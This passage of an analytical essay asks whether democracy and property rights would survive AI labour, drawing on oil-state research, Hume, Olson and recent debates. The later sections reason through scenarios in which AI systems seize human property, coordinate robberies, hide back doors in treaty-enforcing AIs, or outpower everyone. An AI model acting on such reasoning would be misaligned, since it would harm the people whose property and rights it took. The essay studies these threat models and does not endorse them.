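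### Firms that cannot move their workers

Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue in *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019) that the most advanced firms have become more dependent on particular places, because they need highly skilled people who learn from one another and whose knowledge is hard to write down. A drug company can move its money quickly, but it cannot easily move 5,000 researchers who have mortgages, working spouses and children at school. Its threats to leave are therefore weak, and a government can tax and regulate it.

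Voters with skilled jobs, and those who hope their children will get them, reward governments that pay for universities and research. Advanced firms benefit from those policies, so on this view they have little reason to want democracy to end.

Boston Review's *The Deep Structure of Democratic Crisis* is less optimistic about the same economy. It argues that industry once supported a broad pro-democracy coalition backed by labour unions, that the shift away from industry has split this coalition, and that governments have lost power to capital. Iversen and Soskice's argument may hold for a drug company's researchers but not for its cleaners, whom the company could replace anywhere.

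AI labour would weaken the link if it put the researchers' knowledge into software, which a firm can copy to another country in minutes. The firm might still depend on a place for its data centres and power supply. That dependence would give the government leverage over the firm, but it would no longer give the firm a reason to care whether local people were educated or could vote.

### What oil does to governments

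No country has yet run on AI labour, but some governments get most of their income from oil, which makes a lot of money with few workers. Political scientists call a state that depends on such income from abroad a rentier state. If rulers share power because they need people's work and taxes, oil income should make them less willing to share it.

Ross tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10, measured its fuel exports as a share of the economy, and examined how well those exports predicted the country's score five years later. He controlled for income, the previous democracy score, the Muslim share of the population, the year, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

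The predicted harm was much greater in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began to export $10 billion of oil a year.

| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Exports of metals and ores had an effect similar to oil's. Food exports were associated with slightly more democracy, and other farm exports had no clear effect. This pattern fits the labour argument, because farming employs many more people per dollar of exports than oil or mining. It fits the tax argument equally well, because the money from crops usually goes to private sellers rather than the state.

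Ross considered three reasons oil might hinder democracy, and found some support for each. Governments can use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, or to pay for repression. Oil can also make a country rich without moving its people into the specialised jobs that give them bargaining power. Only the last reason depends directly on labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of the opposite path, in which autocrats invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later.

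Ross's study largely compares different countries, which is its main weakness. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so someone comparing it with Sweden may attribute to oil a political difference that predates it. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

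In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared many countries before and after they came to rely on oil or minerals, using data on 168 countries, some of it going back to 1800. They also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region, to check whether oil had stopped a country from democratising along with its neighbours. They found no sign that growing reliance on resources led to dictatorship, and some of their results suggested that it helped democracy.

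Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s but were wrong about the years since about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry. From then on, oil money helped autocrats stay in power. This explanation came after the disputed result, but it makes sense because oil should affect politics only when rulers control the money.

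Researchers still dispute whether oil wealth hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) finds no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) suggests that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places, and notes that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. The evidence that oil has helped existing dictatorships survive since the 1970s is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. The AI argument depends on the second claim if it is to apply to established democracies such as the United States or Germany.

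### Benefits without a vote

Some rulers with oil money do provide for their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* lists Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

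Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers spent more on their people because they feared revolt. The country had faced a long rebellion in its southern province of Dhofar. In their account, the rulers placated people with clinics and schools but gave them no power to remove the sultan.

Qatar separates work from political standing even more sharply. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do most of the work. Qatar could not function without them, yet they have no political rights, partly because the government can deport them and hire others. Its citizens enjoy generous benefits and well-paid state jobs, which shows that people can live well without doing much essential work, at least when there are few of them and their rulers want their loyalty.

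### Norway

Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, yet Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Its state investment fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this success to good government. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

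Norway therefore shows that strong institutions can keep control of a windfall, but not what they would do if citizens' work lost its value, because oil never replaced Norwegian workers. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the government still relies mainly on non-oil revenue and conscripts citizens into the military. The government can tax oil profits at 78 percent partly because an oilfield cannot leave the country, whereas an AI company could threaten to move much of its business elsewhere.

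### Three versions of the argument for AI

Drago and Laine apply the theory of rentier states to AI. They define the "intelligence curse" as the loss of incentive to invest in people when governments and companies get their income from AI. They argue that even if parents always want human teachers, nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the schools.

They add that AI income would make rulers even less dependent on their people than oil income does. Oil runs out, so even a dictator has some reason to develop other industries. He also needs people to pump the oil, guard the wells and run the ministries. AI would not run out and could eventually do all of that work. They also expect competition to hurt generous governments, since a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind its rivals.

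Drago and Laine propose tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 percent across OECD countries. They expect an affected government's revenue to look more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. But Norway still invests in its people and protects their political rights, so a rising corporate share would indicate the curse only if investment in ordinary people also fell or they lost political rights.

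*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes explicit control over a state, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because the state depends on them. It also assumes that implicit control may matter more, and that voting would lose much of its force without it. This could happen without anyone planning to seize power. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones meant. Companies that gained from automation could also use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would bring further automation.

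The paper suggests that people overlook implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can measure how much of democracy depends on it. Oil states are only a partial guide, since even the harshest rely on human officials and soldiers who can refuse an order.

Carvalho adds that an owner served by robots could avoid nearly everyone, whereas a medieval lord had to deal with a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others, which created obligations. In Carvalho's example, a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family stops selling cars and hiring staff, so the government loses the taxes on the family's profits, payroll and shopping. Carvalho also expects shared identity and empathy to fade, so the elite would not support a basic income out of goodwill.

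Such a family would be less independent than this suggests. Its robots would need advanced chips, which it could hardly make at home, and a government could tax its robots and land directly, as many already tax houses. Carvalho's premise about motives is more plausible than his premise about self-sufficiency. But an elite that wanted to stop paying for schools would also need the power to do so, and in a working democracy it would have to win elections first.

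### Pensioners

Pensioners are the most familiar example of people who have political power even though nobody needs their work. Carvalho himself notes that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 percent to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, entirely because of higher Social Security benefits. He considers today's pension systems unaffordable but politically impossible to dismantle.

Older Americans' political strength comes largely from voting. In the 2020 American election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped turn older Americans into active voters by giving them an income, free time and a benefit to defend. A basic income might do the same for people whose jobs AI had taken.

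Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of their earnings, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. People living on benefits would also be a majority, unlike pensioners today.

But pensioners have never had to defend elections on their own. They live among workers, who could strike or stop paying taxes if a government cancelled elections. If hardly anyone worked, almost all voters would, like pensioners, be unable to make either threat. The example shows that people can keep their income without working as long as elections decide who governs, but it offers little evidence about what would keep elections decisive.

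### Institutions that outlast their causes

Political arrangements can long outlast the conditions that produced them. Cheap imported grain cut the British aristocracy's farm incomes from the 1870s, but the House of Lords kept its power to veto most laws until 1911, and most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. The peers' power did eventually decline, as their wealth had. Universal suffrage may be harder to undo, because doing so would mean taking rights from nearly everyone instead of a few hundred families.

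Institutions also last because people punish those who break the rules, and refusing to work has been one way to do so. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike and civil servants' refusal to cooperate brought them down within days. If AI did the work of the economy and the civil service, a government could ignore both kinds of refusal.

Political rights can also be defended without strikes. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, before any strike could have had much effect. Members could get into the building partly because soldiers were reluctant to use force against them. This defence still depended on people the president needed, but as soldiers rather than workers.

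Institutions are therefore a good reason to doubt that democracy would collapse as soon as labour lost its value. Any delay could also give people time to adapt them, for instance by giving citizens new ways to check a government. Institutions give less reason for confidence over several generations, particularly if AI also replaced the officials and soldiers who can refuse to break the rules.

### The power to destroy

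Trammell and Patel reply that real power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being "necessary for production". AI may let more people cause great harm, for example by engineering a virus, and people who could do that would not need jobs to make the powerful listen. Trammell and Patel compare the loss of labour's power to the decline of physical work, after which people stayed fit by going to the gym. Societies could likewise find a deliberate way to give citizens enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world.

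Of the three replies, this one fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model best, because the poor in that model win the vote by threatening revolution, not by withholding work. In principle, it would also hold under full automation. Suppose an owner earns 900 from machines alone, as in the economy where a total walkout cost owners nothing. If people with no role in production could credibly threaten to destroy 100 of that, the owner would gain by paying them any amount below 100 not to.

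However, the owner would gain more by spending 30 on security that removed the threat. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt much easier to detect and defeat. Employers have also tried to break strikes, but they usually wanted the strikers back at work, which limited how far they would go. Nobody would have that reason to hold back against people whose only leverage was the threat of destruction.

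A minority can also hold the power to destroy. A strike usually works only if many people join it, so its strength partly reflects how many support its demands. One person could release a virus for a cause that everyone else opposed, and the virus would kill the poor along with the rich. Trammell and Patel do not explain how to give people a threat that is large enough to secure political rights, small enough to be safe, and available only to groups with wide support. Mass protest comes closest, but it works only if the police and army cannot or will not crush it.

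## What keeps property rights in force

According to step 5 of the argument, the fact that owners and workers need each other has helped keep property secure. How much it has helped depends on why people leave other people's property alone. They may expect the same in return, fear the police, or live under a ruler who earns more by taxing owners than by robbing them. An owner nobody needs is safer under some of these explanations than others.

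### Respect in return for respect

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Justice and Property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), traces property to a convention. Possessions, unlike a strong arm or a good memory, can easily pass from one person to another, and people quarrel over them. So each person leaves other people's goods alone on the understanding, which nobody has to sign, that they will do the same. Hume compares this to two men rowing a boat. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* presents the comparison as a simple game in which each man most wants both to row and least wants to row alone. Once both are rowing, neither gains by stopping, so nobody has to force them.

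The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in *Convention* (1969), using coordination games, in which each player's best move depends on what the other will do. Suppose Anna and Ben farm neighbouring fields, and either could raid the other's barn. Anna's yearly gain comes first in each pair.

| | Ben respects her barn | Ben raids |
|---|---|---|
| Anna respects his barn | 10, 10 | 2, 7 |
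| Anna raids | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

Raiding a peaceful neighbour brings in only 7, because it takes time away from the raider's own field and the neighbour fights back. Anna does best to respect Ben's barn if she expects him to respect hers, and to raid if she expects a raid. With these numbers, she will respect his barn as long as she thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that he will respect hers. Both peace and mutual raiding can therefore last, and a scare that pushes expectations below 40 percent can turn peace into raiding.

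Anna does not employ Ben, trade with him or need him for anything. Hume also thought that the rules of property should ignore how well an owner uses a thing, because people would never stop arguing about how well it was used. In the next section of the *Treatise* he writes that justice "never regards the fitness or unfitness of objects to particular persons". On this account a useless owner is as secure as a useful one, so Guive Assadi can apply Hume's account to a world where AI systems do the work.

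The convention does depend on Ben's ability to fight back. If he couldn't, Anna might gain 13 by raiding, and she would raid whatever she expected him to do. Hume accepted this implication in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make people feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of kindness, but that they could own nothing against our will.

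The convention also depends on people having something to lose by breaking it. Suppose Carl has no field and earns 6 a year working on Anna's. If raiding her barn would bring him 4 but lose him his job, he leaves it alone. If a machine replaces him, he has no reason to hold back unless he has another income of at least 4 that he would lose by raiding. That income could be a share of the harvest. So workers' usefulness has supported the convention by giving people without property an income that depends on it, but other kinds of income could do the same.

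A common objection is that some people will act like Hume's "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules but breaks them when he can profit unnoticed. *Stability, Convention and the Sensible Knave* discusses this as a difficulty for any theory in which self-interest makes people both set up and follow the rules. Two people can watch each other, but in a city of a million a thief may never meet his victim again.

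### Force and the people who supply it

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a convention could not hold without force behind it, and that promises without the sword "are but words". Without a common power that people fear, he wrote, a man owns only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it.

The Boston police strike of September 1919 gave both philosophers some support. Nearly three-quarters of the force walked out, and crowds looted shops until the governor sent in the state guard. Most Bostonians stole nothing, as Hume would expect, but the looting showed why shopkeepers wanted police. The strikers lost their jobs, and their replacements got better pay.

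In *Guard Labor* (2004), Bowles and Jayadev tried to count the people whose work is to enforce claims rather than produce things. They also counted prisoners and the unemployed, because the threat of prison or of losing a job keeps other people in line. They estimated that guard labour made up about a quarter of the American labour force in 2002.

| Group | Share of the labour force, 2002 |
|---|---|
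| Supervisors | 15.7% |
| Unemployed | 4.8% |
| Police, guards, prison staff and prisoners | about 4.1% |
| Military | 1.5% |
| Total | 26.1% |

The total was about 6 percent in 1890, but about two-fifths of the rise since then comes from a jump in supervisors between 1929 and 1948, and the method of counting them changed over that period. Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that many supervisors also solve technical problems or train people.

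The make-up of guard labour matters more for property rights than its total size. Supervisors and the unemployed make up more than three-quarters of it. They serve to get effort out of employees, as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, and do little to stop anyone from taking the factory. If AI did the work, owners would no longer need this part of guard labour, even if policing had not been automated. They would still need police, guards and soldiers.

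In Bowles and Jayadev's model, owners' wealth grows at the after-tax rate of profit, minus what they lose to theft and confiscation. Unemployment keeps workers disciplined but also increases those losses. Suppose that at 90 percent employment the profit rate is 10 percent, taxes take a fifth of profits, and owners lose 2 percent of their wealth a year. Their wealth then grows by 6 percent a year. If raising employment to 93 percent cuts the profit rate to 9.8 percent and losses to 1.5 percent, their wealth grows by 6.3 percent. Owners as a class therefore gain from creating more jobs than would maximise their profits. If AI did the work, they would have to weigh the cost of jobs that production doesn't need against the cost of benefits or more police.

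Bowles and Jayadev also compared rich countries. Guard labour ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States, and unequal countries had more of it. They later compared only protective service workers in 16 countries, and found that the United States had both the most such workers and the most inequality. The Society Pages reproduces this comparison. It can't establish that inequality creates a need for guards, though inequality may do so. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that Americans may also be readier to call the police about a noisy party when a Swiss neighbour would knock on the door.

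### Guards who cannot refuse

People who protect property can refuse to do it, and Hume noticed that this limits even a tyrant. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". That opinion is usually just habit. Hume observes in *Of the Original Contract* that most people no more ask why they obey than why things fall.

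The habit can break quickly. In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers who had been firing on crowds mutinied and joined them. The Tsar abdicated within days, and before the end of the year the Bolsheviks had abolished private ownership of land.

Machines have already taken over some supervision. In the 1980s American trucking companies fitted trucks with recorders that logged speed and idle time, and Bowles and Jayadev report that drivers slowed down. Machines that could also patrol, arrest and fight would change how property is protected in at least two ways.

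Cheaper guards reduce what an owner would pay local people to leave property alone. For example, if security costs 30, an owner facing a threat of destruction would pay at most 30 to prevent it.

The other change is that machines have no opinions that could turn them against a ruler, so their use depends only on who controls them. This would not necessarily make owners safer. Soldiers may refuse to seize a factory, just as they may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with machine police would not need soldiers to do it. A private owner could buy enough guards to stop thieves, but hardly enough to stop an army. Automated enforcement would therefore make property depend less on the cooperation of ordinary people and more on whoever commands the strongest machines.

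### A ruler with a stake in production

Such a commander might still choose to protect owners. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, using the example of Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits he drove out. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit expects to rob the same people every year, so he does better to take only part, which gives them a reason to sow next year's crop, and to protect them from other thieves.

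In Olson's theory, security does depend on usefulness, because the ruler protects people for what they will produce. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that this treats dictators as if they were maximising profit, which is hard to believe of Stalin or Mao. Both ruled securely for decades while their policies starved millions of the people they taxed. The theory is better at explaining why a ruler would gain from restraint than at predicting whether he will show it.

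Olson also argues that a majority of voters has more reason than a dictator to limit taxes. Suppose the tax rate is a third, and collecting one more dollar would shrink the national income by $3. A dictator would gain the dollar but lose $1 in other taxes (a third of $3), so he would break even. A majority that earns a third of the country's market income would also break even on taxes, but it would lose $1 of its own earnings, so it prefers lower taxes. AI labour could weaken this restraint, because a majority with no wages and few assets would have the same interest as the dictator and would tax owners up to the point where revenue stopped growing.

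### When seizure pays

Even a stationary bandit may prefer to take everything once. Olson points out that a dictator who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset that is worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. A simple formula extends this to a ruler who expects to stay. Respecting property pays if

t(y − y′)/r > K

where t is the tax rate, y is yearly output with secure property, y′ is yearly output after a seizure, r is the interest rate and K is the value of the assets. The left side is the tax revenue the ruler would lose for good by seizing them. Dividing by r turns a yearly sum into its present value, so 30 a year at 10 percent is worth 300.

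Suppose t is 0.3, y is 100, r is 0.1 and K is 200. If a seizure would cut output to 20, the ruler would lose future taxes worth 240 to gain 200, so he leaves the assets alone. If output would fall only to 90, he would lose taxes worth 30 for the same gain, so he is much better off seizing the assets.

The size of y′ depends partly on whether the owner was useful and partly on how other owners react. Suppose the assets are a steelworks that produces 30 of the 100. Under new management it would produce 20 if other people know how to run it, and nothing if only the owner does. Other businesses produce the remaining 70, but their output would fall to 20 if their owners feared they were next and stopped investing.

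| Can others run the steelworks? | Do other owners take fright? | Output after seizure (y′) | Value of lost taxes | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 20 | 240 | Respect |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 180 | Seizure |
| No | No | 70 | 90 | Seizure |
| Yes | No | 90 | 30 | Seizure |

In this example the owner is safe only if he is hard to replace and seizing the steelworks would frighten other owners. If the steelworks were worth 150 instead of 200, the other owners' fear would be enough to protect him even if he were useless. Owners who contribute can therefore protect one who doesn't, as long as the ruler cannot convince them that their case is different.

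North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, note that medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but that several turned on their lenders once a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late 13th century, after Italian merchants had begun lending on a larger scale. In 1294, when the Riccardi, Italian lenders from Lucca, could not supply the money he wanted for a war, Edward seized their assets too.

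War makes seizure more tempting because a king who may lose his throne cares less about future taxes. In the formula, this works like a higher interest rate. If r doubles to 0.2, the lost taxes in the top row are worth only 120, so seizure pays there too.

### England after 1688

North and Weingast argue that England solved this problem by taking the decision away from the king. The early Stuart kings had raised money through forced loans. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent, but the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, only Parliament could raise taxes, the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and changing the terms of a loan required Parliament's consent. Parliament represented wealthy people, including the kind who lent to the government. It had also helped to remove two kings within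 living memory, which gave later monarchs a reason to keep to the rules.

Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40 percent of national output. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

The main criticism is that property was already safe before the Glorious Revolution. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, argues that English property rights had been relatively secure since the 13th century, so the revolution can't have made them secure. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, describes other critics who find that neither interest rates nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply after 1688. Cox still thinks the revolution mattered, but credits a different set of constitutional reforms. There is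 better evidence that the government changed how it treated its creditors than that farmers' land became safer.

In either version, the Crown needed wealthy people for their taxes and loans, and their security did not depend on anyone's labour. Parliament also did not protect all claims equally. In the 18th and 19th centuries it passed thousands of acts enclosing open fields and common land. Many cottagers had grazed a cow there by custom but got nothing because they could not prove a legal right.

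An employer's need for labour can be a reason to keep workers' property insecure. Fergusson (2012), in *The Political Economy of Rural Property Rights*, proposes that large landowners who depend on peasants' work may favour weak rights to the peasants' plots, because peasants who can't live off their plots have to work for wages. Caribbean planters had smallholders evicted for the same reason. AI labour would remove that motive, though a landowner might still want the plots.

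### Mexico's protected owners

Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico for most of the years from 1876 to 1911, had no Parliament to make his promises believable. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Haber, Razo and Maurer, 2003) argues that he did not need one, because investors care only about their own property. Díaz protected a chosen group of owners and gave powerful politicians a share of the profits, so robbing those owners would have made enemies of the politicians too.

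Banking illustrates the method. *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (Wasserman, 2005) describes how an 1897 act let each state governor award one bank charter, which inevitably went to the governor's allies. The banks got local monopolies, the governors got a stake in the banks, and the government got credit from the largest bank.

The system broke down in the civil war that began in 1913. The winning side closed two-thirds of the banks and took the gold and silver reserves of several important ones. Manufacturers fared much better. Haber, Razo and Maurer find that political turmoil had little effect on the size, ownership and productivity growth of industry, except in 1914–17. The seizure formula suggests one reason, which is that silver keeps its value when it is stolen, while a cotton mill is worth little to an army that cannot run it.

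After 1918 the labour movement also began to protect the manufacturers. According to Wasserman, the main union federation, CROM, supported the government in fraudulent elections and against armed rebels. Factory owners got tariffs against foreign competition, and workers got higher wages and secure jobs. The government would have lost CROM's support if it had ruined the factories. This is the clearest case in which workers' jobs protected their employers' property, and it required workers who were both employed and organised. Foreign creditors had no such ally in Mexico, and the government stopped paying them.

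Oil companies employed fewer people and relied on other defences. The constitution of 1917 threatened their ownership, but Haber, Maurer and Razo (2003), in *When the Law Does Not Matter*, argue that changes in the law make little difference when an industry's technology makes it hard to expropriate or when foreign governments will defend it. Both defences could weaken, and by 1931 the major companies were already running down their investment in Mexico, so they had less future production to withhold. In 1938, after a dispute over wages, the government expropriated them. Many foreign specialists left, but Mexican oil workers had the skills to keep the industry going without the owners. A government that seized an automated oilfield and gained control of its software would need neither the owners nor the workers.

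## Whether property would outlast its owners' usefulness

Once AI had taken over their work, people who lived off their property would be as unnecessary as the owners of an automated oilfield. They could lose that property in four ways. Suppose Maria has no job and lives on shares worth $1 million, which pay her $40,000 a year.

| Kind of loss | What happens | What Maria has left |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Someone takes the shares | Nothing |
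| Taxation | A yearly tax takes 3.5 percent of their value | The shares and $5,000 a year |
| Rewriting | A new law lets companies stop paying dividends to outside shareholders | Shares that pay nothing |
| Dilution | Newer fortunes outgrow hers and bid up the price of land and energy | The shares and $40,000 a year, which buys much less |

Only seizure openly breaks the rules of property. Governments change taxes and company law all the time, and dilution can happen without anyone deciding on it. Arguments that property would survive mostly concern seizure, so even if they are right, Maria could still end up poor.

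### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi has made the most detailed case that owners would be safe. He imagines a future in which AI systems earn wages, own property and do all the work, while people live entirely off their assets. The AIs could take those assets by force, but he thinks they wouldn't, for five reasons.

1. Property is a focal point, a convention of the kind Hume described.
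2. Seizing one group's property weakens everyone's confidence in the convention.
3. AIs that own property and expect to become obsolete would fear being next.
4. No group of AIs could coordinate well enough to rob people and safely stop there.
5. AI develops gradually, so AIs will have joined the existing property system before they can do without it.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere.

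Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, gave Assadi two other explanations in episode 48. Alaskans would put up a fight, and an American in Ohio can easily imagine being in their position. But people who produce nothing might not fight AIs, and AIs might not easily imagine being in their place.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an online essay, tries to separate the reasons for restraint that depend on human nature from those that don't. People who plan to rob a minority have to recruit a majority before somebody reports them. If they succeed, they belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, so they could be robbed next. Both reasons would apply to AIs. Compassion and conformity also restrain people, but AIs may lack them.

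### Useful or not

Filan's main objection is that usefulness provides an obvious line between those who still contribute and those who don't. If stronger AIs did 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs did 40 percent and people did none, the weaker AIs could watch the stronger ones rob people and conclude that they themselves were safe because they still contributed. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* makes the same point about any clear division, since a seizure on one side can look like a special case to those on the other. The essay therefore recommends having many kinds of robots, and mixtures of robots and humans, all under the same laws.

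Assadi replies that newer AIs will eventually make the weaker AIs obsolete too, and the weaker AIs will then be living on their savings just as people are. Like anyone who expects to stop being useful, they have reason to oppose a rule that takes property from owners when that happens.

Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, reasoned this way in August 1941 when he preached against the Nazi programme of killing disabled people. He warned that if the state could kill the unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler halted the gassings three weeks later, after about 70,000 deaths, though doctors went on killing patients by other means. Historians disagree about how much the sermon contributed. Galen's listeners also had relatives in the institutions, which AIs would not.

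The more there is to take, the stronger this fear would need to be to prevent seizure. Suppose an AI has savings of 100 and would get 5 from robbing people. It would then have 105, so the robbery would leave it worse off on average if the precedent raised its own chance of later losing everything by more than about 5 percentage points. If it stood to gain 100, that threshold would be 50 points. Dilution would therefore make people safer from seizure, because they would have less worth taking.

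The fear also depends on progress continuing, because the last generation of AIs would have no successors to worry about. If everyone knew which generation would be last, the one before it would expect to be robbed however it had behaved, so it would gain nothing by sparing people. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier generation, back to the first. Assadi answers that fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing even if science were finished, so no AI could be sure of staying useful. Filan suggested that AIs might stay useful through upgrades, and that designers could make AIs easier to upgrade than people. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too.

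Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might hesitate to rob people, because that could provoke weaker AIs to go on strike. Human owners' safety would then depend on labour again, this time by AIs. Filan objected that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs.

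### Coordination and speed

AIs that trusted each other completely could agree to rob people and then stop. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would produce such trust. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal because each hides what it knows, or because neither can guarantee its future behaviour. AIs might share the numbers that make up their neural networks, but nobody can yet reliably read intentions from those numbers. They might build another AI together to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

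Better coordination among AIs might still leave people out, as people leave out animals. Assadi thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't explain an offer to them. In Assadi's comparison, Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob him, and he doesn't have to understand its corporate structure to own his cart. Filan pointed out that pigs plainly don't want to die and people kill them anyway, even though this sets a bad example for future AIs. Assadi replied that animals don't respect each other's lives either, and that most people have never thought about the example they are setting. The ice-cream comparison also leaves out the police, who would arrest anyone from Amazon who stole the man's cart.

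Assadi acknowledges that none of this would restrain a single AI more powerful than everyone else combined. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software ever faster on existing chips, at 5 to 10 percent. It would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. He thinks there is about an even chance that recent AI research has met this condition, but that research had the help of growing supplies of chips and data. He also expects a long period of cooperation because AIs' abilities are so uneven. Around the start of 2026, he noted that models that solved olympiad mathematics problems struggled to book a flight, though such examples date quickly.

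Many independent AIs bring a different danger, because any one of them could start seizing property. Filan imagined that each had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, and that others would then join in. With 200 such AIs, the chance that at least one would start is 63 percent. Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that they would if they legally owned their own software and computing resources. Such AIs would have good reason to stop one AI from taking over everything, but less reason to stop all the AIs from dividing up what people own.

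### A retirement home, a stake and a contract

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case much earlier. *Prefer law to values* (Hanson, 2009) compares a world of far more capable robots to a country where one plans to retire. Hanson argues that a retiree needs his neighbours to respect property more than he needs them to share his values, and that he is safest if they use the same law among themselves as they use with him. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that older generations could use retirement and bequest contracts to pay younger ones to stay loyal. Later generations would hesitate to break these contracts for fear of undermining the others they relied on. The comparison makes the humans' position look somewhat safer than it would be, because a retiree can move away if the country turns against him.

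Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on what people can offer AIs at the start. People will own the factories, power contracts and computers, and early AIs will still need people for physical work. AI companies that rented these assets from people would grow faster than any that tried to build a separate civilisation. Patel therefore wants AIs to have a stake in existing institutions, on terms they would find easier to accept than to escape. He thinks a 99 percent tax would drive them away. His argument is stronger on why AIs would join these institutions than on why they would stay, since they could eventually build their own factories.

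In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They begin with a game in which people and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. Both sides therefore attack. Enforceable contracts let them also make small trades, each worth 3 to each side, for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

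This calculation does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein say that doing so would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each side values each trade more than 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. Peace could therefore hold at a discount of about 20 percent a year if the trades were daily, but would fail at 1 percent a year if they were yearly.

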